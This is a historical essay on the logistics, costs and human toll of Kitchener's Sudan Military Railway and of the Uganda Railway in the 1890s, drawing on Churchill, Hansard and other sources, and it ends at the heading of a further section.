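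Work on the desert line began on 1 January 1897, but most of the gangs were still on the Kerma line and didn't move to the desert until May.

| Date in 1897 | Railhead | Average pace since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Wadi Halfa | |
| 8 May | Mile 40 | 550 yards a day |
| 20 July | Mile 130 | 1.2 miles a day |
| 7 August | Mile 130, waiting for the capture of Abu Hamed | |
| 1 November | Abu Hamed, about mile 230 | 1.2 miles a day |

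By 20 July the builders were close enough to Abu Hamed for Mahdist camel riders to reach them. The builders waited until Major-General Archibald Hunter, marching up the river from Merawi, captured the town on 7 August. The line to Abu Hamed opened on 31 October according to an official despatch, or on 1 November according to Churchill.

Churchill writes that the pace became remarkable after Hunter's victory, and on the best day the gangs laid 5,300 yards, or three miles. But by his own figures, the average was no higher than in the early summer. Moore-Morris puts the railhead at only mile 100 on 7 August. If that is right, the gangs averaged about a mile and a half a day afterwards, the same rate the Manawatu Herald gives. Churchill's mileage for July may therefore be too high.

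The telegraph advanced with the track, and each load of rails came with a share of poles, insulators and wire. Lieutenant Manifold, who ran the army's telegraphs, also put up a line from Merawi to Abu Hamed, so messages could travel round the bend of the river and back across the desert. The wire helped protect the builders. Their camp kept three days' water in reserve, and if raiders broke the track behind it, a repair train had to get through before the water ran out. If the raiders cut the wire too, staff at Wadi Halfa would know from the silence that something was wrong.

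### Water as cargo

When the work began there was no known water along the route, so every train had to carry enough for its engine to reach the railhead and return. Girouard obtained a hundred tanks of 1,500 gallons each, mounted them on trucks and joined them with hoses. Suppose a train can carry P tons, its engine uses w tons of water a mile and the railhead is d miles away. The cargo it can deliver is

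P − 2wd

The formula for a porter's load also applies here, with water in place of food. Suppose a train can carry 200 tons and its engine uses 30 gallons of water a mile. A gallon weighs 10 lb, so w is about 0.134 tons a mile.

| Railhead | Water for the round trip | Left for cargo |
|---|---|---|
| Mile 50 | 3,000 gallons (13 tons) | 187 tons |
| Mile 100 | 6,000 gallons (27 tons) | 173 tons |
| Mile 150 | 9,000 gallons (40 tons) | 160 tons |
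| Mile 230 | 13,800 gallons (62 tons) | 138 tons |

For the longest trip, the train would need ten tanks, which would hold 67 tons of water when full, including a small reserve. That is a third of what the train could carry, which agrees with Churchill's statement that water would eventually take up one-third of the carrying power of the material trains. The real calculation was harder, because an engine uses more water uphill and the line climbed to a summit about 1,600 feet above Wadi Halfa, some 108 miles out.

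The loss was serious but manageable. On these figures, the cargo would not fall to zero until about mile 750, whereas a porter who carried all his own food reached that point at about 190 miles. The 2,500 builders would also need another 22 tons of water a day, at two gallons each, so the supply train mattered as much as the train carrying the rails.

In early July 1897 the army started digging a well at mile 77, on Kitchener's initiative, and after five weeks found plenty of water 90 feet down. A second well, which Churchill places at mile 132 and Moore-Morris at mile 126, succeeded in October. The engine in the example above, if it could refill at mile 77, would need 41 tons of water to reach mile 230 and return to the well, instead of 62 for the whole journey. Refilling at both wells would reduce this to less than 30 tons.

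Churchill credits the wells with saving nearly a month. The well at mile 77 must have saved most of that time, because the other was ready only in the last few weeks of construction. He also admits that luck played a large part in finding water. Engineers later bored eight more wells, all of them deeper, and found no water in any.

### The labourers and the dead

The Railway Battalion took on another 1,500 men for the desert line, including Egyptians, Nubians, Dinka, Shilluk and Ja'alin, as well as prisoners from the Mahdist army. Churchill presents the prisoners as released men who worked willingly. Moore-Morris writes that the labour force included convicts and prisoners, and that an Egyptian infantry battalion guarded it. The soldiers may have been there mainly to keep raiders away, since Churchill calls them an escort, but prisoners of war in the middle of a desert had little opportunity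 to refuse the work.

A correspondent of The Times visited the railhead in August 1897. His report, *The Nile Expedition* (Papers Past), describes men who grew stronger on regular rations and seemed to enjoy the work. Some still wore Mahdist uniforms with the coloured patches torn off. One of them, Somid, had been a bugler in an Egyptian army that the Mahdists destroyed in 1883. His captors took him to Omdurman, where he made his life easier by playing the fool and became jester to the emir Bishara. Kitchener's army recaptured him in 1896, and he now entertained the gangs with imitations of Bishara.

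The same correspondent reports that rarely more than 12 of the 2,000 workers were on the sick list, mostly because of accidents. He presumably got this figure from the officers in charge. Even if it was accurate in August, it does not cover the rest of the construction or include deaths.

The records are fuller for the Dongola campaign, when cholera spread up the Nile and along the railway. Churchill counts 919 deaths in the expeditionary force: 19 British soldiers, 260 Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers and 640 followers. Later in the chapter he gives the army's cholera deaths as 130, less than half the 279 soldiers in his first count. Neither count lists railway workers separately.

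Polwhele and Cator, two of the eight engineer subalterns who worked on the two lines, died. Churchill lists Polwhele among the victims of the cholera epidemic, but Welsby gives the cause as enteric fever (typhoid). Vallom, the civilian who had run the engines and workshops at Wadi Halfa for eleven years, died during the epidemic.

Neither Churchill nor the Times correspondent gives a death toll for the labourers who crossed the desert. Welsby's team recorded 46 construction camps on the Nile line, many with rows of tent bases still visible. A group of mounds on a small hill beside one camp may be a cemetery.

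## 1897 to 1899: how the railway supplied the conquest of Sudan

When the rails reached Abu Hamed at the start of November 1897, Egyptian troops already held Berber, some 130 miles further up the Nile, sooner than Kitchener had expected. After Hunter took Abu Hamed in August, the Mahdist commander at Berber saw no reinforcements coming, feared that the local people would turn on him, and left on 24 August. A week later forty irregulars from the Ababda, a desert people allied with Egypt, rode into the town and took over the grain store. Kitchener and Lord Cromer, the British consul-general in Cairo, decided to keep Berber, and by mid-October five battalions were there. Churchill thought feeding them was the hardest supply problem of the war.

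Until the railway came closer, much of their food travelled by camel from Merawi, through rough, thorny country. The camels never lost less than 30 per cent of their loads, so transport officers had to send at least 143 tons for every 100 that arrived.

### A box of biscuits from Cairo to Berber

The army's biscuits came from a former gun factory near Cairo, which the Egyptian War Department had converted in 1892 into a food depot with its own flour mills. The depot could make 60,000 rations of biscuit a day. The Egyptian harvest of 1895 was poor, so the army had to buy 5,000 tons of grain from India and Russia before it could start the campaign of 1896. For more than a year the troops up the Nile ate 20 tons of flour a day, equal to nearly 700 porters' head-loads.

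Churchill lists the stages by which one box of biscuits reached Berber in December 1897.

| Leg | Miles | Transport |
|---|---|---|
| Cairo to Nagh Hamadi | 340 | Train |
| Nagh Hamadi to Aswan | 205 | Boat |
| Aswan to Shellal | 6 | Train |
| Shellal to Wadi Halfa | 226 | Boat |
| Wadi Halfa to Dakhesh, the railhead | 248 | Military railway |
| Dakhesh to Shereik | 45 | Boat |
| Shereik to Bashtinab | 13 | Camel |
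| Bashtinab to Omsheyo | 25 | Boat |
| Omsheyo to Geneinetti | 11 | Camel |
| Geneinetti to Berber | 22 | Boat |

The journey covered 1,141 miles: 594 by train, 523 by boat and 24 by camel. The box changed transport nine times, five of them in the last 116 miles. All supplies for 10,000 men in the field took the same route. The two camel tracks round the rapids and the river stretches where sailing boats had to wait for the wind could carry the least, so they limited how much reached the army. If the camels at Shereik fell sick, biscuits piled up there even if the trains were running well.

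Even so, boats and camels did far better than porters could have. With the load and ration used earlier, bringing 10,000 men a kilogram of food each per day over those 116 miles would have required about 16,500 porters on the road at a time.

The engineers had hoped to stop building at Abu Hamed because, according to earlier surveys, the river was clear upstream. But cataracts appeared when the water fell, so Kitchener had to find more money and extend the line to the Atbara, a river that joins the Nile south of Berber. The railway advanced about a mile a day, replacing boats and camels on one stretch of the supply route after another.

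### The winter alarm and the battle of the Atbara

On 18 December 1897 Kitchener heard at Wadi Halfa that the Khalifa's whole army was about to march north. He telegraphed Cromer for a British brigade and ordered most of the troops in Dongola to Berber. The infantry and guns went down the river to Kerma by boat, took the Nile line back to Wadi Halfa and crossed the desert to Dakhesh. The trip from Merawi took four days. That summer Hunter's column had taken eight days to march the much shorter route up the river to Abu Hamed. By 5 August, two days before it attacked the town, three men had died and 58 had dropped out exhausted.

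Three British battalions came from Cairo in January, and a fourth, the Seaforth Highlanders, came from Malta. The Seaforths were still at Wadi Halfa on 13 March and had joined the army near the Atbara by the 16th. Churchill writes that they left the train at Geneinetti, but by his own dates the line had only just reached Bashtinab, 36 miles short of it. From the train, half of them finished the journey by steamer and half by camel. Moving the troops slowed construction because they and their food took up trains that could have carried rails.

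The Khalifa never made the attack that Kitchener feared. He had gathered some 60,000 men outside Omdurman, his capital, which faced the ruins of Khartoum across the Nile. His commanders could not agree on who should lead the army, and on 23 January he sent it back into the city. He then allowed Mahmud, his general at Metemma, to advance without the main army, taking about 12,000 fighting men.

The Mahdists planned to go round Kitchener's army through the desert, take Berber and cut the railway. Burleigh, in *Khartoum Campaign, 1898*, presents this as Mahmud's idea, whereas Churchill credits Osman Digna, who had joined Mahmud from the east. Kitchener moved 14,000 men up the Atbara to block the way. Mahmud swung further out and reached the river at Nakheila, but his men could not carry enough water to get from there to Berber. He dug in there behind a thorn fence.

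Kitchener then waited for almost two weeks while Mahmud's army went hungry. Gunboats took an Egyptian battalion to Shendi, where it captured Mahmud's depot on 27 March. Mahmud's men at Nakheila were living on dom palm nuts, and many deserted. On 8 April nearly 11,000 infantry stormed the camp after more than an hour of shelling. Kitchener's army had 559 men killed or wounded, most of them in the few minutes it took to get through the fence and trenches. The official estimate of Mahdist dead was 3,000, plus 40 emirs. Barely 4,000 of Mahmud's fighters reached safety at Gedaref, in the east. Sudanese soldiers of the Egyptian army captured Mahmud.

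### Three months' stores in a week

The railway reached the camp at the mouth of the Atbara on 3 July 1898. In less than a week, trains brought enough stores for three months, so the line could carry about thirteen times what the army used. This is believable, because if the troops still ate 20 tons of flour a day, two trains a day carrying about 130 tons each could have delivered three months' flour, about 1,800 tons, in a week.

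Kitchener used the spare capacity to bring up a second British brigade, heavy guns and three new gunboats, the *Sultan*, the *Melik* and the *Sheikh*. The gunboats crossed the desert in sections, some so bulky that the railway staff had to make special arrangements for other trains to pass them at the sidings. Kitchener spent the hottest months at Abadia, north of the Atbara, overseeing the gunboats' assembly. Because the British troops could come and go quickly, they did not have to stay long. The second brigade arrived in August, and within five weeks British troops were on their way home.

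The army that advanced on Omdurman had 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian soldiers, with most of the Egyptian force in Egyptian and Sudanese infantry battalions. It had 44 guns and 20 Maxim machine guns on land, and the gunboats carried another 36 guns and 24 Maxims. It also had about 3,500 camels and 3,600 horses, mules and donkeys to feed.

Beyond the Atbara the army depended on the river for supplies. The British infantry and the stores went south in steamers and barges, while the Egyptian division marched. At Royan island, within a few days' march of Omdurman, Kitchener cut his link with the Atbara and took food for 21 days. The soldiers carried two days' worth and boats carried the rest. Signallers had been laying the telegraph wire on the ground because they had no time to put up poles. Dry sand had insulated the wire, but heavy rain on the night of 31 August soaked the sand and the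 line stopped working. The army therefore fought the main battle of the war without a working railway or telegraph connection.

The Khalifa attacked on the morning of 2 September with about 52,000 men. About 6,000 others had deserted over the previous two nights. Kitchener's troops stood in a long curve with their backs to the Nile, and their artillery opened fire at about 3,000 yards. The first attack collapsed before it reached their thorn fence. Kitchener then set off for the city too early and left one brigade, under Colonel Hector MacDonald, exposed on the plain. Two more Mahdist forces attacked it in turn. MacDonald turned his battalions in time to face both, but his men had barely three cartridges each when a British battalion arrived to help.

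Kitchener's army had 482 men killed or wounded. The Mahdists had 9,700 killed, according to a count on the field that officers later corrected, and perhaps 10,000 to 16,000 wounded. Another 5,000 were taken prisoner.

### What the war cost

Churchill gives the spending for the whole war in Egyptian pounds, each worth £1 0s. 6d. in British money.

| Item | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Railway | £E1,181,372 | 50% |
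| Telegraph | £E21,825 | 1% |
| Gunboats | £E154,934 | 7% |
| Military expenditure | £E996,223 | 42% |
| **Total** | **£E2,354,354** | |

The railway cost more than the fighting. Britain paid £800,000, about a third of the total, first as a loan and then as a gift, and Egypt paid the rest. For the money Egypt also had 500 miles of railway and 900 miles of telegraph. Dividing cost by length gives

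£E1,181,372 ÷ 500 ≈ £E2,363 a mile of railway

£E21,825 ÷ 900 ≈ £E24 a mile of telegraph

A mile of the railway cost nearly a hundred times as much as a mile of telegraph wire. The unfinished Suakin–Berber line of 1885 had cost far more, at about £46,000 a mile.

These averages are rough. The lengths Churchill gives for the parts of the railway add up to more than 540 miles, which would bring the cost below £E2,200 a mile. The 33 miles to Sarras already existed in 1896. He does not separate the cost of the track from that of engines, workshops and repairs. The cost per mile also varied, because the desert line needed little more than a low bank of sand, while between Abu Hamed and the Atbara, where it sometimes rained, the engineers had to build ten bridges and sixty culverts. The telegraph figure combines wire on poles with wire on the ground, and trains that were already running delivered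 much of the material.

The railway's share of one half also needs caution, because Churchill mentions the troops' extra pay but not their ordinary pay when he describes the military expenditure. If the table leaves out ordinary pay, the railway accounted for half of the additional cost of going to war but less than half of the army's full cost.

### Was the railway decisive?

"The Khalifa was conquered on the railway," wrote Churchill, who had led a troop of lancers at Omdurman. Kitchener had tried to keep him out of the campaign, according to HistoryNet. Burleigh, who covered the war for the *Daily Telegraph*, also thought that everything had depended on transport. He finished his book in December 1898, before Churchill's came out, so he did not take the idea from it. Burleigh believed that the serious supply problems ended when the line reached Abu Hamed, but they seem to have continued.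 Two months after the trains got there, camels still had to carry supplies for Berber around two sets of rapids.

The best evidence for the claim comes from the winter of 1897–98. Kitchener's troops were spread along the Nile from Dongola to Berber, and the Khalifa could have crushed the part nearest to him. The railway let Kitchener bring the rest round from Merawi in days and add four British battalions by March. It also brought enough food for him to wait while Mahmud's men starved at Nakheila, whereas in many earlier expeditions the invaders had been the ones short of food.

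Other parts of the conquest depended much less on the railway. Hunter's column took Abu Hamed after a march with camels, and Berber fell while the railhead was still in the desert. The first gunboats on the upper river did not need the desert railway either. In August 1897 their crews got them up the Fourth Cataract with the help of hundreds of local Shaiggia men hauling on ropes, though one boat capsized. From then on the gunboats could scout, raid, land troops and threaten every Mahdist crossing of the river, although they took up only 7 per cent of the budget.

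Machine guns and artillery explain why the battles were so one-sided. A well-fed army of 26,000 with spears would not have beaten 52,000 men while suffering only 482 casualties. Churchill's argument takes the weapons for granted. He reasoned that modern firepower had left little to chance in open country, so the only remaining difficulty was getting the army there. On that view, victory required both the weapons and the railway, and the railway was harder to provide. The events of 1885 give him some support, because Britain had better weapons than the Mahdists then too and still withdrew. But the comparison is imperfect, since both the weapons and the Egyptian army had improved by 1898.

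His account of the battle also undermines his statement that the Khalifa's doom was sealed when the first troop train reached the Atbara. He writes that the generals feared a Mahdist attack in the dark the night before the battle, when the troops could fire effectively only at short range. He imagines a rout from which perhaps a few hundred men might escape. He also thinks MacDonald's position would have been almost hopeless if the last two attacks had come together, though he does not believe this would have changed the result.

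The Khalifa had lost the loyalty of many of his subjects before Kitchener's army arrived. In June 1897 he ordered Mahmud to station his army at Metemma, the main town of the Ja'alin. Their chief, Abdalla Wad Saad, protested, and after the Khalifa insulted him he asked Kitchener's army for help. His letter reached Merawi on 24 June. Officers there sent 1,100 rifles across the desert by camel, but Mahmud attacked on 1 July, before they arrived. The 2,500 defenders had only 80 working rifles, and Mahmud's men killed nearly all the defenders and many of their children. The revolt failed but helped Kitchener. The Khalifa trusted the river peoples even less afterwards, and Ja'alin survivors reoccupied Metemma in 1898 and cleared Mahdist positions on the east bank opposite Omdurman.

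The Khalifa's decisions mattered at least as much. He refused to let Mahmud march on Berber in the autumn of 1897. Churchill judged that Mahmud might have retaken the town as late as mid-January 1898, and that the whole Mahdist army would certainly have done so. The Khalifa let Mahmud go only after Kitchener's troops had gathered. He also abandoned five forts in the Shabluka gorge, where the Nile narrows to 200 yards and a few hundred riflemen could have held up the boats.

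The Khalifa's generals also did not attack the weakest part of Kitchener's supply line. While the army waited near Nakheila, a convoy came up from the Nile every fourth day with only a small escort, and Mahmud never attacked it, although he had plenty of cavalry. A few raids would have forced Kitchener to build forts along the route and take soldiers away from the fighting. The railway worked so well partly because nobody seriously tried to stop it.

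The campaign also benefited from luck, including the two wells found in the desert. In September 1896 contrary winds delayed the supply boats for the march on Dongola, but the wind changed on the first day of the march and twelve days' food arrived with the troops. Mahmud's decision to advance without support was also lucky for the invading army, though the troops that met him were there because of the railway.

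The evidence supports a narrower claim than Churchill's. Without the railway, Kitchener could probably have held Abu Hamed and perhaps Berber, but he would have struggled to feed 26,000 men further south or to bring British troops up for a few weeks and send them home. The railway made a large army possible at the right time, but the Khalifa's decision to send his men across an open plain in daylight also contributed to Kitchener's victory.

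### The pursuit of the Khalifa

The Khalifa rode out of Omdurman on a donkey as Kitchener entered it. Egyptian cavalry set off after him that evening with enough food to last the men until morning and enough fodder to last the horses until noon. A steamer took more supplies up the White Nile, but 300 yards of shallow water and swamp kept the cavalry from reaching it. They tried again further on, failed and turned back. Friendly Arab riders followed the Khalifa's trail for nearly 100 miles before they learned that he was two days ahead and had plenty of food.

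The war ended quickly along the rivers. Steamers took Kitchener up the White Nile to Fashoda, where he found a small French expedition, and took Hunter 400 miles up the Blue Nile by 29 September. Mahdist garrisons surrendered on the way, and Hunter left posts along his route. The campaign was harder away from the rivers. A column of 1,350 men from Kassala captured Gedaref on 22 September after nearly losing the battle. It was then blockaded there for weeks, with as many as 270 of its 400 regulars sick, until a relief force arrived after travelling by steamer and marching 100 miles.

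The Khalifa had gone west into Kordofan, where there were no navigable rivers and few wells. In January 1899 the Sirdar's brother, Colonel Walter Kitchener, went to find him, 125 miles from the Nile, with about 1,600 men and as many animals, nearly all of them camels. Camels could march for about five days between drinks. Each man was allowed one pint of water a day, but each horse needed six gallons, so the colonel took only twelve cavalry. He expected to find 1,000 warriors, but he came to an abandoned camp big enough for 20,000 people, and then to a strong position with at least 2,000 riflemen in its front line. He turned back that night. Camels died all along the return route, and starving villagers came out of the bush to eat them.

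For most of 1899 the Khalifa lived in Kordofan, raiding villages and rebuilding his following. In October the government assembled some 7,000 men on the White Nile to attack him at Jebel Gedir, a hill about 80 miles inland. The first 50 miles had no water. The Khalifa moved off before the leading battalions got near, and the whole force went back to Khartoum.

In November the Khalifa came back towards the White Nile, hoping to retake Omdurman. On the 12th his advance guard fired on a gunboat near Abba Island. This time the government could use its steamers. Two Sudanese battalions mobilised the next day, and by the 20th a force of about 2,300 regulars and 900 Arab riflemen had gathered on the river under Sir Reginald Wingate. They beat the advance guard, then marched by night to the wells at Gedid, with men collapsing from thirst. They found the Khalifa's camp seven miles beyond the wells.

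Churchill described the Khalifa's final defeat in a chapter he added for his 1902 edition. Wingate's men opened fire before sunrise, on about 25 November. When the Mahdist attack failed, the Khalifa dismounted, sat down on his sheepskin with his emirs around him, and died there. About 3,000 fighting men surrendered, with 6,000 women and children. Three of Wingate's men were killed and 23 were wounded.

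## 1895 to 1906: the Uganda Railway, the mutiny of 1897 and the Nandi wars

In August 1896, while Kitchener's engineers were relaying the old railway up the Nile, the House of Lords debated a bill to pay for a line from Mombasa to Lake Victoria. The Nile flows out of that lake in Uganda, so whoever held Uganda held the headwaters on which Egypt and Sudan depended. Farnworth's *Railways in Colonial Times in what was known as 'British East Africa'* lists this among the reasons for wanting good communications with Uganda.

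Britain had taken over Uganda from the Imperial British East Africa Company, which had given it up as a bad investment. In 1890 the company had planned a railway with 60 miles of two-foot-gauge track, but it laid only seven miles, and the rails were later used for a tramway in Mombasa.

### The case for the railway

According to Hansard, Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, gave the Lords two reasons for building the line. The first was that it would help suppress the slave trade. Slaves reached the coast in caravans, and a railway would carry goods so much more cheaply than porters that ordinary caravans would disappear. Officials could then assume that any remaining caravan was carrying slaves.

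Salisbury's second reason was control. A rising had broken out that year in Matabeleland, in present-day Zimbabwe, and he saw a danger when a government's authority ran "very far in advance of your power of moving up either supplies or forces". Uganda was 600 miles from the coast, the first hundred miles had almost no water, and porters had to carry all supplies in 60 lb loads. An opposition peer supported the railway but doubted Salisbury's statement that tsetse flies infested the whole road, because he had always understood that they lived only along a few miles near the coast.

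George Curzon, the junior minister at the Foreign Office, had put the financial case to the Commons two weeks earlier. According to Hansard, he said the government was spending £40,000 a year on porters to supply Uganda and that rail would reduce this to £6,000. Moving a dismantled steamer to Lake Victoria would cost £12,000 by porter and £1,100 by train. So many of the steamer's parts had been lost on the road that he doubted anyone could put it together. He also hoped for trade in cotton, rubber, cereals and coffee, and warned that Germany would build a railway to the lake if Britain did not.

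Henry Labouchere, the Liberal MP for Northampton, disagreed with nearly all of this. He argued that Britain could do more against the slave trade by ending slavery in Mombasa and Zanzibar, and that Uganda would export little except ivory. He also predicted, correctly, that the line would cost more than £5 million, when the government was asking for £3 million.

Curzon's saving of £34,000 a year could not have paid for the railway. The Treasury financed the line with annuities that cost £319,112 a year, according to Farnworth (2020), *The Uganda Railway at the beginning of 20th Century*, which cites Hill's history of the line. Even if the railway had cost only £3 million, annuities on the same terms would have cost about £174,000 a year, five times the saving. Hamshere's *The Uganda Railway* describes the motives as philanthropic and strategic rather than commercial, and these figures support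 that view. Ministers did talk about trade, but freight alone could not have justified the line.

### Freight and travel time before and after

Before the railway, sending goods from the coast to Uganda cost £60 a ton, or about £1 12s. for a 60 lb load, according to the Encyclopaedia Britannica. Curzon's figures suggest that the government paid more. His £40,000 a year would have moved 667 tons at that rate, or about 2,070 loads a month. Matson estimates that the Uganda administration needed 1,200 loads a month in 1899. If it sent the same number in 1896, the government paid about £104 a ton.

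The £60 a ton may be the price of carriage alone, while the £40,000 may also have covered lost loads, escorts, food and the staff of the road stations. The government may also have sent more goods in 1896 than in 1899, though this seems less likely because it had more troops to supply by 1899. A range of £60 to £100 a ton fits both sources.

The rates after the line opened are easier to establish. In February 1907 an MP asked what the railway charged to carry alcohol, and Hansard (1907) records the answer in rates per hundredweight. The table converts these to rates per ton. The Entebbe rates include the lake crossing.

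| Goods | Mombasa to Nairobi, per ton | Mombasa to Entebbe, per ton | Entebbe rate as a share of £60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer | £4 15s. | £10 10s. | 18% |
| Wine | £6 17s. | £14 3s. | 24% |
| Spirits | £12 5s. | £23 18s. | 40% |

Beer travelled as second-class goods and spirits as fourth-class, so first-class goods were probably cheaper to carry than anything in the table. The railway therefore cut the cost of carriage to Uganda by at least 60 per cent, and by more than 80 per cent for ordinary stores. Curzon's promise of an 85 per cent cut was close to the figure for ordinary stores.

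Travel time fell by an even larger factor. Matson mentions a change of route that would save caravans 45 miles, or four days, which implies a pace of about 11 miles a day. At that pace, a caravan would take between seven and eight weeks to travel 600 miles. A train averaging only 12 miles an hour could cover the 584 miles to the lake in about two days, and a steamer then took passengers and goods across.

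### From Mombasa to the lake

The engineers had harder country to cross than Girouard had in the Nubian Desert. The line climbs from the coast to 7,600 feet at the edge of the Rift Valley, 346 miles inland. It drops to about 6,000 feet on the valley floor, climbs again to 8,321 feet on the Mau plateau and then descends to the lake at 3,738 feet. The line used a one-metre gauge so that the builders could get engines and wagons quickly from India, where many lines used it. The railways of Sudan and southern Africa used 3 ft 6 in., so a line from the Cape to Cairo would have had a break of gauge here.

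Work began in 1896 with a timber viaduct 1,700 feet long between Mombasa island and the mainland. By the end of the year about 4,000 Indian labourers had arrived, and more than half of them had malaria. An outbreak of bubonic plague in India then stopped recruitment for months. Beyond the railhead the builders relied on animals. All the camels died, and so did all but six of the 800 donkeys, more than nine-tenths of the oxen and over a third of the mules. The engineers later imported four traction engines to do some of the work.

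| Date | Miles from Mombasa |
|---|---|
| End of 1896 | 23 |
| June 1898 | 170 |
| End of 1898 | 256 |
| End of May 1899 | about 327 (Nairobi) |
| March 1901 | 483 |
| December 1901 | 584 (Port Florence, now Kisumu) |

Farnworth says the railhead reached mile 256 at the end of 1897, but this must be a slip for 1898, because Hansard records Curzon telling the Commons in June 1898 that only 170 miles of line were finished. From the end of 1896 the railhead advanced just under a third of a mile a day on average, about a quarter of the pace in the Nubian Desert. Attacks on the workers by two man-eating lions contributed to the delay, stopping construction for three weeks in December 1898.

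The steepest obstacle was the eastern wall of the Rift Valley. The permanent route down it needed viaducts and would take a long time to build, so the chief engineer, George Whitehouse, built a temporary cable railway that dropped 1,500 feet in four stages. On the top and bottom stages, loaded wagons going down pulled empty ones up. The two middle stages had a slope of 1 in 2, too steep for ordinary wagons to stand on, so the wagons rode on special trucks with level decks, which a powered drum lowered on an inch-thick wire rope. The cable railway allowed the gangs to lay another 170 miles of track before the permanent line into the valley was ready in November 1901. The rails reached the lake on 19 December, and the first locomotive followed a week later.

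### The workers and the bill

The government brought nearly all the construction workers from India. A parliamentary answer in February 1899, recorded in Hansard, accounts for the 14,283 men recruited so far. At the end of December 1898, 12,019 were still at work, 769 had gone home at the end of their contracts, 1,015 had gone home as invalids and 480 were dead. According to another answer that month, nearly 10 per cent of labourers were in hospital in the worst season and between 2½ and 5 per cent at healthier times. The main diseases, according to Hansard, were malaria, diarrhoea, dysentery, liver complaints, scurvy and ulcers. Doctors usually had to send home men who had both scurvy and ulcers.

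Conditions did not improve. Of the 31,983 Indians who came to work on the line over the whole construction period, 2,493 died and 6,454 returned as invalids, according to Mangat's history of Asians in East Africa, cited in Daily Monitor's *The Uganda Railway that had death and method to its lunacy*. The share who died rose from 3.4 per cent at the end of 1898 to 7.8 per cent by the end of construction. Some rise was to be expected, since the men had by then spent longer on the works. Some 6,700 of the workers settled in East Africa. The lions killed 28 Indians, about one in ninety of the Indian dead, and an estimated 135 Africans, whose deaths nobody counted accurately.

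Africans also worked along the line, not always by choice. Ruchman (2017), in *Colonial Construction*, traces the coercion and exploitation of labour on the railway from the 1893 survey to 1903 and links them to the later settler colony in Kenya.

The official estimates and spending changed as follows.

| Date | Amount | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| 1892 | £2,240,000 | Estimate from the first survey |
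| August 1895 | £1,750,000 | Railway committee's estimate for 657 miles |
| July 1896 | £3,000,000 | Limit set by Parliament |
| June 1898 | Just under £3,000,000 | Estimate with 170 miles finished |
| March 1908 | About £5,300,000 | Spent so far |
| March 1908 | £5,502,592 | Issued by the Treasury for the railway |

The committee's low figure comes from a press cable in the Evening Post, *Opening Up Central Africa*, and the 1896 limit comes from Hansard. Reference works disagree about the final cost mostly because they use different totals. The gap arises because about £200,000 of the £5.5 million issued was still going into additional works (Hansard, 1908). The Britannica's £5,331,000 and the £5,317,000 in *British and German East Africa, and Uganda* are close to the amount spent. British taxpayers had paid about £7.9 million, including interest, by the time the annuities ended in 1925.

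In April 1895 a contractor, Pauling, had offered to build and equip the whole line for £2,240,000. A minister explained in Hansard (1909) that the government refused because it would have lost all control over materials and construction. He blamed the increase in cost on a hasty first survey, unexpected difficulties and a complete change in the character of the line. If the last point is true, Pauling would have built a much poorer railway for the money. In 1896 Salisbury blamed the rising estimates on optimism, which he called "the original sin of the engineer".

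Each mile of the Uganda Railway cost between £9,100 and £9,400, about four times the average for Kitchener's railways in Sudan. The line lost £49,690 on its running costs in the fifteen months to March 1903 and £60,101 in the following year. It made a small profit in 1904–05 and a profit of £56,678 the year after, but the latter covered less than a fifth of the annual payment on the capital.

### The mutiny of 1897

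The railway had its first military test while the railhead was still far from Uganda. The Uganda Rifles consisted largely of Sudanese soldiers, who complained of poor food, low pay and constant postings to remote places, according to the Families in British India Society. In September 1897 three of their companies received orders to escort an expedition under Major Macdonald, the engineer who had surveyed the railway five years earlier. Herbert Austin, one of Macdonald's officers, wrote in a passage reproduced by Blackwell's that the men had already shown "grave disaffection" at Kampala when they learned that they were to go on another long expedition.

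The escort deserted at Ngare Nyuki, in the Rift Valley, and turned back towards Uganda. According to the chapter outline of Austin's book, posted on Electric Scotland, the mutineers sacked the Nandi station, passed Mumia's and reached the fort at Lubwa's, near where the Nile leaves the lake. The garrison there joined them. Macdonald's column fought them outside the fort on 19 October, and the mutineers then murdered Major Thruston and their other European prisoners. Macdonald besieged them for almost twelve weeks. On 9 January 1898 they escaped across the water and made for the Nile, according to Hansard. Mwanga, the former king of Buganda, had meanwhile crossed back from German territory to fight the British, and Macdonald had to march south to stop him.

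The unfinished railway carried large numbers of troops about 100 miles inland, a sixth of the way to Uganda. This spared them a march through the dry stretch that had worried Salisbury, where water was hardest to find, but it saved only about nine days at a caravan's pace. The troops still had to march some 500 miles, which would take more than six weeks at the same pace, with porters carrying most of their baggage because so many of the transport animals were dying. Part of the force first had to sail from India. The Auckland Star's *The British Campaign in Uganda* names officers of the 27th Bombay Light Infantry among those Macdonald commended.

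The troops already in the country therefore kept the mutineers shut up at Lubwa's during the most dangerous weeks. African allies also did much of the later fighting. Semei Kakungulu, a Ganda commander, and his men helped to defeat and capture Mwanga and King Kabarega of Bunyoro in 1899. A completed railway could have brought troops from Mombasa to the lake in two days, and Farnworth says the army's use of the line gave new impetus to its construction.

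Suppressing the revolt took until 1899, and some mutineers held out longer. A despatch published in The London Gazette in September 1902 describes an attack on one of their settlements, near the junction of the Oloin and Toshi rivers. The mutineers had built rectangular houses in the European style, a sentry platform and a tall flagstaff, and the officer who attacked them thought they were imitating a government station.

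### The road beyond the railhead in 1899

The Indian regiment also needed porters to get home. In March 1899 William Grant, an official in Uganda, took its baggage down to the railway with a caravan of Basoga porters, more than 1,400 of whom died of dysentery on their way home. The outbreak began at Kiu, the railhead camp. Officials took over carts to move the sick and brought in a settler who was a doctor, but Grant could not control thousands of men strung out along the road. Burial parties went out from the stations, but many bodies lay where they fell. Over more than five years of railway building, 2,493 Indians died, fewer than twice as many as the Basoga who died on this one journey.

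A second party of 1,400 followed Grant's and lost 46 porters between Ravine and Mumias, north-east of the lake. A private trader's caravan of Basoga and Baganda ran out of food after sickness detained its leader, and left thirty dead by the roadside. The government then banned employing Basoga or Baganda porters east of Mumias. Later that summer smallpox broke out at Nairobi, the new railway headquarters, and spread along the road until all transport stopped. Trevor Ternan, the acting commissioner of Uganda, eventually ordered the caravans to proceed whatever the consequences.

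The advancing railway shortened the march, but until it reached the lake it also brought many workers and porters together in camps where disease spread easily. Porters then carried the disease hundreds of miles further. Famine in the country behind the railhead made this worse, because the stations at Naivasha and Ravine could not buy enough food for their own people, let alone for passing caravans.

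### Wire, posts and the Nandi

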